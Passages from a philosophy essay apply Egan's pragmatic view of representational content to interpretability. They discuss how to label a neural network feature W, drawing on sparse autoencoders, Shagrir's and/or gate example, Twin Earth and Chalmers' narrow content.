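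Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can separate vehicles from content so cleanly. They argue that neuroscientists find vehicles by first guessing what some activity represents, so content can't be a mere addition to the theory. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that such a guess is a placeholder that can guide discovery without being part of the finished theory. Sparse autoencoders support this answer, because they find directions without a guess about content. But autoencoders of different sizes find different directions, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. The choice of vehicle may therefore depend on our purposes too.

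Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that even the mathematical function a system computes may depend on content. Suppose an electronic gate's output is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "or". If low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes "and", because its output is low only when both inputs are low. This problem is serious for brains but less so for artificial networks, because engineers have already decided which voltages stand for which numbers.

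### Which label for W?

In the first test case, Egan's view allows all three labels for different purposes, as long as W tracks closely enough what each label describes. A researcher studying word prediction might prefer "the word 'water' and its synonyms". On this view, there is no further fact about which label is correct, but "violins" would be wrong for any of these purposes. Heemskerk's test could rule out some candidates by showing what the rest of the network can read from W. If later layers use W's activity on gin and on muddy rivers in the same way, the test gives no reason to prefer "water" to "clear drinkable liquid", and a more technical description of W's triggers might be better than either.

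Egan describes a close parallel to the Twin Earth case. She imagines a visual mechanism whose states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism track shadows. A textbook writer covering both planets invents the word "edgedow" for edges and shadows alike, but readers find the new book harder to use. Similarly, "H₂O" could be a good label for W on Earth and "XYZ" on Twin Earth, while a researcher comparing the two networks could use a term that covers both liquids. That term wouldn't reveal a content that every copy of W must share, because an identical W on a third planet might track something else.

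Heemskerk's test favours one label for both planets, since neither network can detect the difference between H₂O and XYZ. Chalmers allows both answers. If we include the environment, W can represent a different liquid on each planet. But Chalmers also thinks mental states have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system and is therefore the same for exact duplicates. He suggests that for most explanations we can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose very little.
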